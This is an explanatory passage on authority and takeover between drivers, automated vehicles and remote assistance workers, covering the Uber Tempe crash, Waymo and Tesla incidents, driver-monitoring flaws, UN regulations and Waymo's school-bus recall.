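| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path, too late to steer round her; a one-second delay began |
| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | The delay ended; an alert sounded and the software planned to slow gradually |
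| 0.02 | 63 | | The operator turned the wheel, which switched the software off |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software could not work out where she was going. It predicted an object's path partly from the object's earlier positions, which it discarded whenever it reclassified the object. The software therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

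Uber had built in the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay applied whenever avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a more abrupt change in braking than the software allowed. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the crash. It would not brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so removing the delay alone would not have changed much in Tempe.

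The recorded speeds imply that the SUV was about 22 metres from the woman when the delay began. Stopping from 70 km/h in that distance takes a deceleration of roughly 0.85 g. Police calculated that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, so it could barely have stopped in time if the brakes had reached full force instantly. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, but the impact would still have been much slower than 63 km/h.

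Uber's procedures required the operator to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. But she was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and prevent the crash.

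The operator had completed the same test route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB attributed her long distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Supervision can therefore get worse as automation improves. Uber had made complacency more likely by removing the second operator from its test cars about five months earlier. Its supervisors also rarely reviewed video from the camera that faced the operator.

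The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. The design relied on a person to handle every emergency too severe for the software. Monkhouse (2022) argues in *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* that automation calls into question this habit of treating human control as the main protection against hazards.

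The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Disabling Volvo's system avoided these conflicts but left no other automatic system to brake hard when Uber's software did not.

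Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the SUV was travelling at about 69 km/h, the top speed at which Volvo's system could respond to pedestrians. But when Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, repeated the scenario with a dummy on a test track, the same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

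By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had resolved the conflict between the two braking systems by changing its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. Uber also phased out the delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed.

### Taking over by accident, or only in part

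In June 2018, a Waymo test car hit the median of a motorway in Mountain View, California, after its only safety driver apparently dozed off. According to Quartz's *Waymo's self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep*, relaying a report by the news site The Information, the driver touched the accelerator and unwittingly switched off the self-driving software. A bell signalled the switch to manual mode and another alert followed, but the driver responded to neither, so nobody was steering.

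The software treated pressure on a pedal as a decision to drive. Uber's test cars had a similar rule, and their software switched off when the driver braked, steered, accelerated or even unfastened the seat belt. The rule makes sense for an alert driver, who needs to be able to take over instantly, but a pedal sensor cannot distinguish an intentional press from the weight of a sleeping driver's foot.

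Other cars hand over only part of the driving when the driver presses the accelerator. In a Tesla on Autopilot, pressing it overrides the cruise control, including its braking, while the car keeps steering. This partial override was at issue in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on and his foot on the accelerator. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that he drove through an intersection at about 100 km/h while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

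McGee became responsible for the car's speed when he pressed the accelerator, but he was not watching the road. Giving him full control might not have helped, because he would then have had to steer as well, as the dozing Waymo driver did. The car might have prevented the crash by ignoring the accelerator and braking, but a car designed to do this could also stop an attentive driver from accelerating out of danger.

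In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla had to pay $43 million of the $129 million in compensatory damages, plus $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of $243 million. Tesla argued that a pre-trial agreement capped punitive damages at three times its own share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to $172 million. The plaintiffs' side said the cap was a multiple of all the compensatory damages, so the full amount stood.

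In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition led by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, each filed a brief supporting Tesla. The coalition objects to what it sees as a new duty on carmakers to adopt non-standard features. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

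### Taking over and making things worse

In October 2018, another Waymo test car was driving itself at about 34 km/h in the middle lane of El Camino Real, a main road in Mountain View. A car in the lane to its left began to move across to avoid a lorry blocking two lanes. According to Waymo's official collision report (2018), the test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and began to change lanes to the right. The Waymo car collided with a motorcycle coming up from behind at about 45 km/h. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) confirmed that the motorcyclist was injured and the car was under manual control.

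Waymo's chief executive at the time, John Krafcik, said the software had been tracking both the merging car and the motorcycle while the driver focused on the car ahead. Digital Trends quoted him as saying that, in Waymo's simulation, the software would have slowed the car and moved it slightly within its lane, avoiding a collision. This was what Itoh and colleagues call a conflict of information gathering, and the machine had the better information.

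That may well be true, but the evidence is the company's own simulation of a single crash. Takeovers that prevent a crash produce no collision report, so cases like this one cannot show whether test drivers do more harm than good. In a more ambiguous case from Uber's records, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane. The operator took control to avoid it and hit a parked car instead, which may have been the better of the two outcomes.

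Lu and de Winter cite Nilsson's finding that drivers who encounter an automation failure prefer steering to braking. The Waymo driver changed lanes, and the Tempe operator turned the wheel just before the impact but did not brake until 0.7 seconds after it. Steering is risky for a driver who has just started paying attention, because it takes the car into space they may not have checked.

### How long does a takeover take?

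In a typical takeover experiment, a person sits in a driving simulator while the car drives itself. When the car reaches something it cannot handle, such as an accident ahead, a light and a sound warn the person to brake or steer within a set time. Researchers measure how soon the person looks at the road and puts their hands on the wheel, and how well they then drive.

Gold and colleagues concluded that drivers need at least 7 seconds' warning to take over safely. Merat and colleagues found that drivers taking over from a Level 3 system needed around 40 seconds to resume and stabilise control. Lu and de Winter, who review both experiments, attribute such differences to the simulated conditions and to different definitions of a takeover. The two results are compatible, because a driver can have their hands on the wheel within seconds and still steer unsteadily for much longer.

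A car travelling at 120 km/h covers 233 metres during a 7-second warning and 1.3 kilometres in 40 seconds. At 60 km/h, the limit of BMW's discontinued Level 3 option, it covers half those distances. A Level 3 car must keep driving for several seconds after a takeover request, which may be long enough for the driver to start steering but not to regain full control.

Across the experiments in the review, drivers needed more time at higher levels of automation, and shorter warnings led to worse takeovers. Naujoks and colleagues found that people reacted faster to a combined light and sound than to a light alone, but Biondi and colleagues found that a beep could distract drivers and worsen their driving.

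These experiments are a poor guide to the crashes described above. They usually measure how drivers respond to a warning, but the Tempe operator got an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. In a Level 2 car, the driver has to notice the problem without warning. How long this takes depends on whether they are watching the road, and it could be far longer than any takeover time measured from an alert.

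### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a driver is wrong about which system is on, and therefore about which tasks the car is doing. This could easily happen with Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the system in detail and examines two crashes in which 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles.

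BlueCruise has two modes. In hands-free mode, which works only on certain mapped motorways, a camera checks that the driver is watching the road. Hands-required mode works on most roads with clear lane markings, and the car also checks for the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If the driver accelerates past 129 km/h in hands-free mode, the car switches to hands-required mode. Each mode has its own icon on the instrument panel.

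One of the crashes happened in San Antonio, Texas, in February 2024. Ford had data from about ten minutes of that trip, ending five and a half minutes before the crash. During the recorded period, the car switched repeatedly between manual driving, adaptive cruise control and BlueCruise. It went from hands-free to hands-required mode twice, and both times it displayed an alert and detected the driver's hands on the wheel within two seconds. The driver seems to have understood those changes, and the NTSB did not attribute the crash to mode confusion.

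But a driver who knows which mode is on can still be wrong about what the car will do. Above 105 km/h, the Mach-E's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a vehicle its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this to avoid sudden braking for signs and bridges the sensors mistake for stopped cars. The owner's manual warns that the system does not prevent crashes, but it does not mention the 105 km/h threshold. Drivers can also turn off automatic emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise. The mode's name and icon therefore leave out some of what a driver needs to know to decide when to step in.

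### Do systems that watch the driver work?

Carmakers mainly address inattention by monitoring the driver. Older systems rely on the steering-wheel check that a hanging weight can defeat, while newer ones use a camera to track the driver's eyes and head. In the Mach-E, the camera sits on top of the steering column, and the car alerts the driver after they look away from the road for 5 seconds. If the driver keeps looking away, the alerts become more urgent, and eventually the car brakes to 10 km/h or to a stop.

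In San Antonio, a Ford in hands-free mode was travelling at 120 km/h when it hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor its systems braked. In the last 5 seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the navigation screen three times, for a total of 4 seconds, and after each look glanced at the road for 0.4 seconds or less. Even a 0.2-second glance, during which the car travelled 7 metres, was enough to restart the monitoring system's 5-second timer, so the system classified the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

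The other crash happened eight days later in Philadelphia. A Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars at 117 km/h in a roadworks zone with a limit of 72 km/h, killing their drivers. The monitoring system recorded the Mach-E's driver as looking ahead for the last 5 seconds before the crash, but an image from its camera showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators recreated her position in another Mach-E and had a test driver look at a phone held there. The system consistently classified this as looking at the road.

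Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates the safety of new cars, has stricter requirements for its top ratings.

| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected once they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the timer | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, when counting repeated looks |
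| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Classified as looking at the road | Detected as phone use |

The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, well above Euro NCAP's limit for repeated looks. A system that met the requirement should have given another warning, but that warning might not have prevented the crash, because the driver had already received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the impact and looked back at the road only briefly each time.

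NTSB considers Ford's combination of camera and steering-wheel sensing an improvement on steering-wheel sensing alone. It also cites studies of everyday driving in which people did more unrelated tasks, and looked away from the road for longer, with Level 2 systems on than when driving manually. These findings don't show how many crashes monitoring prevents. Comparing crash rates would require reliable counts, and US data are incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and NTSB concluded that the federal database of such crashes probably misses many.

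In March 2026, NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, require driver monitoring systems in all new Level 2 cars. These systems should count repeated short looks away and detect whether a driver is watching the road or looking at a phone held up in front of the road. NTSB asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles and to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use. NHTSA presented early results of its research on monitoring in November 2025 but had not set a standard by the time of NTSB's report. WardsAuto reported that NHTSA's defects office had also opened an investigation. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

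The driver in Philadelphia was also impaired by alcohol, so better detection of distraction would not have solved the whole problem. Ford's monitoring system does not detect impairment, and a drunk driver may be unable to respond safely to an alert. The NTSB therefore repeated an earlier recommendation that new cars detect alcohol impairment and prevent or limit driving.

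## When should a car be able to overrule its driver?

A car could prevent some crashes by refusing a dangerous command, such as when a distracted driver presses the accelerator. Many engineers have opposed this on principle. In "human-centred automation", an approach with roots in aviation, the person must always have final authority over the machine. This principle combines two demands, that the machine should not act without permission and that the person should be able to cancel whatever it does. An automatic brake that the driver can release violates the first demand but meets the second.

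### The case for the driver's final authority

One premise is that the driver is responsible for the car. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they had no power to prevent, so responsibility and authority should go together. But the driver need not have both, because a law could instead make the carmaker responsible whenever a car overrules its driver. Formal authority also doesn't always make blame fair. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, doubt that it is wise to blame an operator who had authority but almost no time to use it.

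Another premise is that the person understands context that the machine misses. *Toward Shared Control Between Automated Vehicles and Users* (Terken and Pfleging, 2020) gives the example of a rock that blocks a lane next to a solid centre line. A car programmed never to cross the line would wait behind the rock, even though the driver can see it is safe to go round. In another example, a cautious car waits for minutes at a busy pedestrian crossing.

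Terken and Pfleging chose these cases from traffic observations and talks with colleagues, and assumed that automated cars would drive defensively and follow every rule. In some of the cases, the user just wants to go faster, by breaking the speed limit or edging into a stream of pedestrians who have right of way, and a car could reasonably refuse. They also want the user to choose manoeuvres while the car steers and brakes, so their cases support giving people some influence over the driving more than giving them final control over all the steering.

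The remaining premise is that machines make errors and somebody must be able to correct them. This is hard to dispute, because software that has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle cannot detect its own mistake. But drivers also make mistakes without noticing, so the same reasoning supports letting the car correct the driver. Which of them needs correcting more often depends on the situation.

### Why the car may need to act first

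Inagaki and Sheridan conclude that people should have final authority over machines in some contexts but not in others. A driver can miss a hazard, misjudge it, or understand it but have too little time to respond. Inagaki and Sheridan therefore defend machine-initiated trading of authority, in which the software acts without asking when it calculates that the driver is late or mistaken.

Their argument compares acting with warning. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does not react. If the software's errors are independent of one another, the chances of preventing a crash are:

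- with a warning: D × N × R
- with automatic braking: D × N

D is the probability that the software detects the danger, N is the probability that it recognises that the driver is not braking, and R is the probability that the driver responds to the warning. R cannot exceed 1, so braking is at least as effective as warning. For example, if D is 0.95, N is 0.99 and R is 0.7, a warning prevents 66% of these crashes and braking prevents 94%.

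False alarms are equally likely with warnings and automatic braking, but a needless warning is only annoying, while needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. The software can reduce false alarms by waiting for more information. Waiting leaves the driver less time to respond, which makes warnings less useful and strengthens the case for automatic braking.

The formulas leave out how rare danger is. Suppose a car encounters 10 such dangers and 100,000 harmless situations in a year, and mistakes one in 1,000 of the harmless situations for dangers. With the probabilities above, braking would prevent about three more crashes than warning, but the driver would also experience 99 needless emergency stops instead of beeps. Automatic braking is worth having only if false detections are far rarer than this.

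Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a driver who starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. With "soft protection", the steering wheel stiffens but the driver can push through. With "hard protection", the car ignores the driver's steering for a while. Hard protection prevents the most crashes, but it does the most harm when the software is wrong, because it blocks a safe lane change. Errors are also more likely with lane changes than with braking. A car can easily tell whether the driver is pressing the brake, but it has to infer a planned lane change from clues such as glances at the mirror.

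Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai had tested both situations in a driving simulator, with software that made no errors. Drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection, even though it prevented crashes more effectively than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but dislike one that stops them from doing what they want. One remedy they propose is to let the driver take back authority, as soft protection does. This is closer to the traditional view than their conclusion suggests, because the driver can still cancel an action the car takes unasked.

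### Three test cases

If a driver faints, nobody can exercise final human authority, so even a firm believer in that principle could let the car stop itself. But an unconscious driver may still lean on the steering wheel or press the accelerator, as the dozing Waymo driver did, and a car that follows every input will follow these too.

A driver who swerves towards an unseen car gives a clear but mistaken command. There may be no time for a warning, so Inagaki and Sheridan's reasoning supports resisting the swerve. But their model considers only whether the next lane is clear. If the driver is swerving to avoid a child, hard protection would keep the car heading for the child. The software has to compare the danger of swerving with the danger of staying in the lane, and with what braking could achieve.

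When a car brakes for a shadow, the driver should be able to cancel the braking, but this helps only if the driver reacts quickly. A car braking at 7 m/s² slows by 25 km/h in one second, which may be too sudden for a lorry close behind to avoid a collision. Better detection would protect the driver more reliably than an override.

### Why the same input can mean different things

Neither the driver nor the car should have the final say in all three cases, so the software has to infer from the driver's input which case applies. Cars commonly treat a firm input as a sign that the driver is aware of the danger. In many models, pressing the accelerator hard or steering sharply cancels automatic emergency braking, and lane keeping gives way when the driver uses the turn signal or steers against it.

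A driver who floors the accelerator may have recognised a false alarm, may be escaping from a vehicle behind, or may have meant to press the brake. A sharp turn of the wheel can be a skilled dodge or a startled reaction. The pedal and steering sensors may record the same movement whatever the reason for it. Requiring more force would filter out accidental touches but not panic, because a panicking driver may press harder than a calm one.

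Other evidence can help, such as whether the driver is holding the wheel, where they are looking and whether their chosen path is clear, but none of it is conclusive. For example, a camera can show that a driver was looking at the road, but not whether they understood what was there.

### What UN rules allow

Three UN regulations cover most of these systems in the countries that apply them, including EU countries. Regulation 79 covers steering equipment, including ordinary lane keeping, and requires that the driver can override steering assistance at any time by a deliberate action. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists.

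| Driver's input | Regulation 171 (Level 2) | Regulation 157 (Level 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Overrides the system's steering; the force needed must not exceed 50 newtons | Overrides it above a set force and duration, which vary with the driver's attentiveness |
| Braking harder than the system | Overrides speed control, which stays off until the driver reactivates it | Overrides speed control; a firm enough press also triggers a takeover request |
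| Accelerating harder than the system | Overrides speed control, which resumes afterwards | May override speed control; a firm enough press also triggers a takeover request |
| Input that creates an imminent risk of collision | Driver's input keeps priority over the system | The car may weaken or ignore the input |

Fifty newtons is about the weight of 5 kg, so most drivers can overpower a Level 2 system with a firm pull. The system may also stay on while the driver steers round a pothole, similar to the cooperative steering IIHS favours. Pressing the accelerator overrides only the speed control, so the car can keep steering, as Tesla's did in the Benavides crash. Regulation 171 also requires the car to monitor the driver's eyes and hands. It bars the Level 2 system from suppressing automatic emergency braking that is switched on, as Uber's software suppressed the Volvo's in Tempe.

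If a driver faints, Regulation 171 sets deadlines for the car's response at speeds above 10 km/h. The car must ask the driver to look at the road within 5 seconds of the driver looking away, and make the request more urgent within another 3 seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin a safe stop within 10 seconds of the more urgent request. The car can therefore take up to 18 seconds to begin stopping, and at 120 km/h it travels 600 metres in that time.

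Regulation 157 gives the car more authority. It counts drivers as attentive if they look mainly at the road ahead, look at the mirrors, or face the driving task. The carmaker chooses how much steering force attentive and inattentive drivers need to override the system, and must justify the figures to the testing body. Pressing a pedal switches the system off only if the driver is also holding the steering wheel. A similar rule might have kept Waymo's test car steering itself when its dozing driver touched the accelerator.

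The regulation also permits hard protection. If the driver's input creates a collision risk that braking at less than 5 m/s² could not avoid, the car may reduce or suppress the input on any control. During an emergency manoeuvre, it may also delay switching off until the danger has passed. This conflicts with the regulation's introduction, which states that the driver can override the system at any time. The car must record each time it suppresses an input, so investigators could eventually learn how often this happens.

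The two regulations thus give more authority to whichever party is driving. That fits the argument from responsibility, but it oddly means that the driving system may block a driver from swerving towards an unseen car at Level 3, under Regulation 157, but not at Level 2, even though the mistake is the same. The Level 2 provisions described here come from the original 2024 text. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists further proposed amendments from May 2026.

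### The US emergency braking rule

The United States has its own standard for emergency braking, No. 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024. It requires all new light vehicles to have forward collision warning and automatic braking that responds to both vehicles and pedestrians (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). Large carmakers had until September 2029 to comply, but by April 2026, litigation and a regulatory freeze had left them unsure whether, or in what form, the rule would take effect (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026).

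On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for its automatic emergency braking mandate to September 2031, but the proposal is not yet final. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the delay to slow technical progress. In preliminary tests, 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

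Most new American cars will have automatic braking in the meantime. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have kept a voluntary pledge to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). The delay affects the stricter performance requirements, which call for the brakes to activate at speeds of up to 145 km/h.

Those requirements make the shadow problem harder. Stopping from 145 km/h at 7 m/s² takes about 115 metres, so the software must identify an obstacle from far away, when the driver may still be planning to steer round it. NHTSA has asked for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking. Its announcement does not mention whether drivers should be able to override the brakes.

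### When drivers overrule a car that can see further

Woide, Stiegemeier and Baumann, in *A Methodical Approach to Examine Conflicts*, created disagreements between drivers and a Level 4 car. In their simulator, 29 people rode along a rural road at up to 100 km/h and repeatedly came up behind one or two cars travelling at 60 km/h. The automated car either overtook or stayed behind. The researchers varied visibility between 50, 100 and 150 metres in fog, and a clear view. They told participants that the car's sensors could see through fog, and asked them to take over whenever they disagreed with its decision.

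| Car's decision | Drivers who took over in clear conditions | Drivers who took over with 50 metres' visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 2% | 83% |
| Stay behind | 95% | 6% |

The conflicts in fog were about information, and those in clear conditions were mostly about waiting behind slow traffic. Woide and colleagues had programmed the car to avoid accidents at all times, so overtaking in fog was safe in the simulation, but some drivers stopped the car from doing it. Telling them about the sensors was not enough to change their minds.

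Their distrust had some basis, however. During training, the car had braked harshly and abandoned an overtaking manoeuvre because of a radar shortcoming. The instruction to question the car's decisions probably also increased the number of takeovers, so the percentages do not predict behaviour on real roads. Participants' acceptance of automated cars fell from 5.03 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale during the experiment, but their scores did not predict when they took over.

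Woide and colleagues argue that it may sometimes be best to let the car decide. Their experiment shows why letting drivers override the car without restriction could be dangerous, but it did not compare the two policies or measure how many crashes each would cause.

### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers and engineers use the standard of meaningful human control rather than final authority. Its "tracking" condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the relevant people, who may include designers and regulators as well as the driver. One such reason is a driver's wish to leave room for a motorcyclist. Its "tracing" condition requires that at least one person can be held responsible for what the system does.

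A driver with an override button may still lack meaningful control, because there may be no time to press it. An automatic brake could meet both conditions for meaningful control without the driver's input, if it acts for reasons the driver shares and somebody is responsible for its design. The standard does not specify whose reasons should take priority when a driver and a regulator disagree.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far drivers experience meaningful human control. They put 24 people aged 23 to 36 in a virtual-reality simulator with a force-feedback steering wheel. The car drove at a constant 50 km/h on a two-way road while overtaking slower traffic, and participants could only steer. At some point in every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and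 the driver had to intervene.

Each participant did four runs with haptic shared control, in which driver and motor steered together, and four with traded control, in which the motor stopped steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque. After each run, participants rated statements from 1 to 10, including ones about whether they had enough control, felt responsible, and felt that the car understood their intentions. The researchers compared these ratings with reaction times, steering forces and how close the car came to a collision.

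With shared control, drivers reacted sooner to the failure, used a lower maximum force and kept a longer time margin from the motorcyclist. The two arrangements did not differ significantly in the average conflict between the driver's and the motor's steering forces. But in runs with more conflict, drivers felt less understood by the car. This was the only one of 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings that the data confirmed.

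The car followed a pre-recorded path and had no understanding of its drivers. George and colleagues infer that carefully tuned steering forces can make drivers feel understood even when the car does not adapt to them. That could make driving more pleasant, but it could also lead drivers to trust the car more than they should.

Drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure reported feeling more in control, the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted. The researchers suggest that a late, large correction may feel more like control than an early, small one. Their sample was small and uniform, and they present the results as preliminary evidence for their method. Still, a carmaker that relied on drivers' ratings to decide how much authority to give them could end up favouring a design in which they react too late.

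## Who decides when a driverless car is unsure?

When a driverless car's software cannot interpret a scene, nobody on board can take over. The car usually stops or slows down and sends a question to a worker in an office, who may be in another country. The worker gives advice, but the software still controls the car. The worker may answer wrongly or too late, and the car may be waiting somewhere dangerous.

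Much of the public information about this work comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. His office reported the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

### From the car's question to the worker's answer

Motional, which develops driverless taxis, described the steps in its reply to Markey:

1. The software meets something it cannot resolve, such as unusual traffic controls at a pickup point, and stops the car.
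2. It sends a worker information about the scene and a proposed plan.
3. The worker approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked area.
4. The software checks the surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it calculates that this is safe.
5. If advice does not solve the problem, the car stays where it is and Motional may send staff to it.

Waymo's cars can ask a remote worker for help, which the company compared to a "phone-a-friend" in a 2024 blog post quoted in a document on the Oregon Legislature's website. The worker can look through the car's outside cameras. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that workers only respond to requests and do not continuously watch any car. Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don't Drive* reports Waymo's statement that the software resolves most requests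 before a worker responds.

All of this is remote assistance, but Tesla also allows remote driving. It told Markey that its workers can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Nearly all the other companies said their workers cannot drive cars remotely.

Waymo comes close to remote driving. Its Event Response Team, a US group that handles crashes and other incidents, can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Particle News describes a tool that prompts the car to creep forward at 2 mph (3 km/h) in rare situations. Whether this counts as remote driving depends on how much the software still does while the car is moving, such as steering or braking for an obstacle.

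Remote driving and remote advice fail in different ways. A remote driver sees a slightly delayed picture, and at 16 km/h a car travels 1.3 metres during a 0.3-second delay. A stopped car waiting for advice can easily tolerate that delay, but it depends on the remote worker understanding the scene.

### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right lane to pick up children. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. It was light and the weather was clear. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended both stop arms on its left side. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and remain stopped.

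NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the next moments from video. An empty Waymo car, approaching from the opposite direction in the left of the two eastbound through lanes, was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus in the lane to the Waymo's right before a worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".

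The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed it. There was no crash. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, so the Waymo did no worse than the other five. But its software had initially done the right thing, and the Waymo passed the bus because of a mistake by the person whose job was to prevent one.

When the NTSB published this preliminary account on 3 March, it had not determined why the worker answered "No". Markey's office asked whether the worker lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated information because of a slow connection. Neither explanation looks likely. The Waymo workers who need only a foreign licence are overseas, and this one was in Michigan. The delay from Waymo's US centres is typically about 0.15 seconds, which hardly matters when a bus is stopped with its stop arms out.

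### Can the software reject bad advice?

Every company assured Markey that its software would ignore dangerous advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, wrote that its software acts on a suggestion "only if and when it can find a way to do so safely". Motional says its vehicles will not proceed if the software detects an object in the planned path. Nuro, which supplies driverless technology to carmakers, says its software overrides risky input from workers. Waymo says its software can reject suggestions.

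Such checks work best when the advice conflicts with something the software can detect itself. If a worker approves a path and a pedestrian steps into it, the car can stay put. In Austin, however, the software could not reject the worker's answer without determining whether the bus's signals were active, which was the question it had sent to the worker. A check for obstacles would not have helped if the lane ahead was clear, because the law makes drivers wait in case a child runs into the road later.

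The software could still treat the answer as evidence, not as an order. Suppose it calculates a probability p that the bus is active, and workers answer such questions wrongly with probability e. If their errors do not depend on the software's, the probability that the bus is active after a "No" is:

p·e / (p·e + (1 − p)(1 − e))

Suppose workers are wrong 1% of the time. If p, the software's estimate of the probability that the bus is active, is 0.5, a "No" leaves a 1% chance that it is. If p is 0.95, the chance is 16%, and a car that always follows the answer would illegally pass a bus about one in six times that a worker says "No". In that case, the software should keep the car stopped and ask a second worker, because passing an active school bus could kill a child, while waiting behind a lorry that resembles one wastes a minute or two.

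Formally, then, the software has final authority over the car. In practice, the worker decides whenever the software has no independent basis for disagreeing.

### School buses before and after the recall

Waymo's cars had already passed school buses for a different reason. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, one of them approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), and judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

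The cause was a conflict between two goals in the software. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the path. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, lists 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

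Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November so that staying stopped for the bus took priority. It filed a formal recall in December. By then, Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year. The district's letter, quoted in The Robot Report, describes a Waymo passing a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

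Five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo told the district about the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some may have involved cars that had not yet received it. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools when children were arriving or leaving. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo refused.

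Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses. Koopman roughly estimated that their record was perhaps ten times worse. Settling this would require knowing how often its cars and human drivers encounter stopped school buses and how often they pass them. Most of the reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while a report in Atlanta requires a witness.

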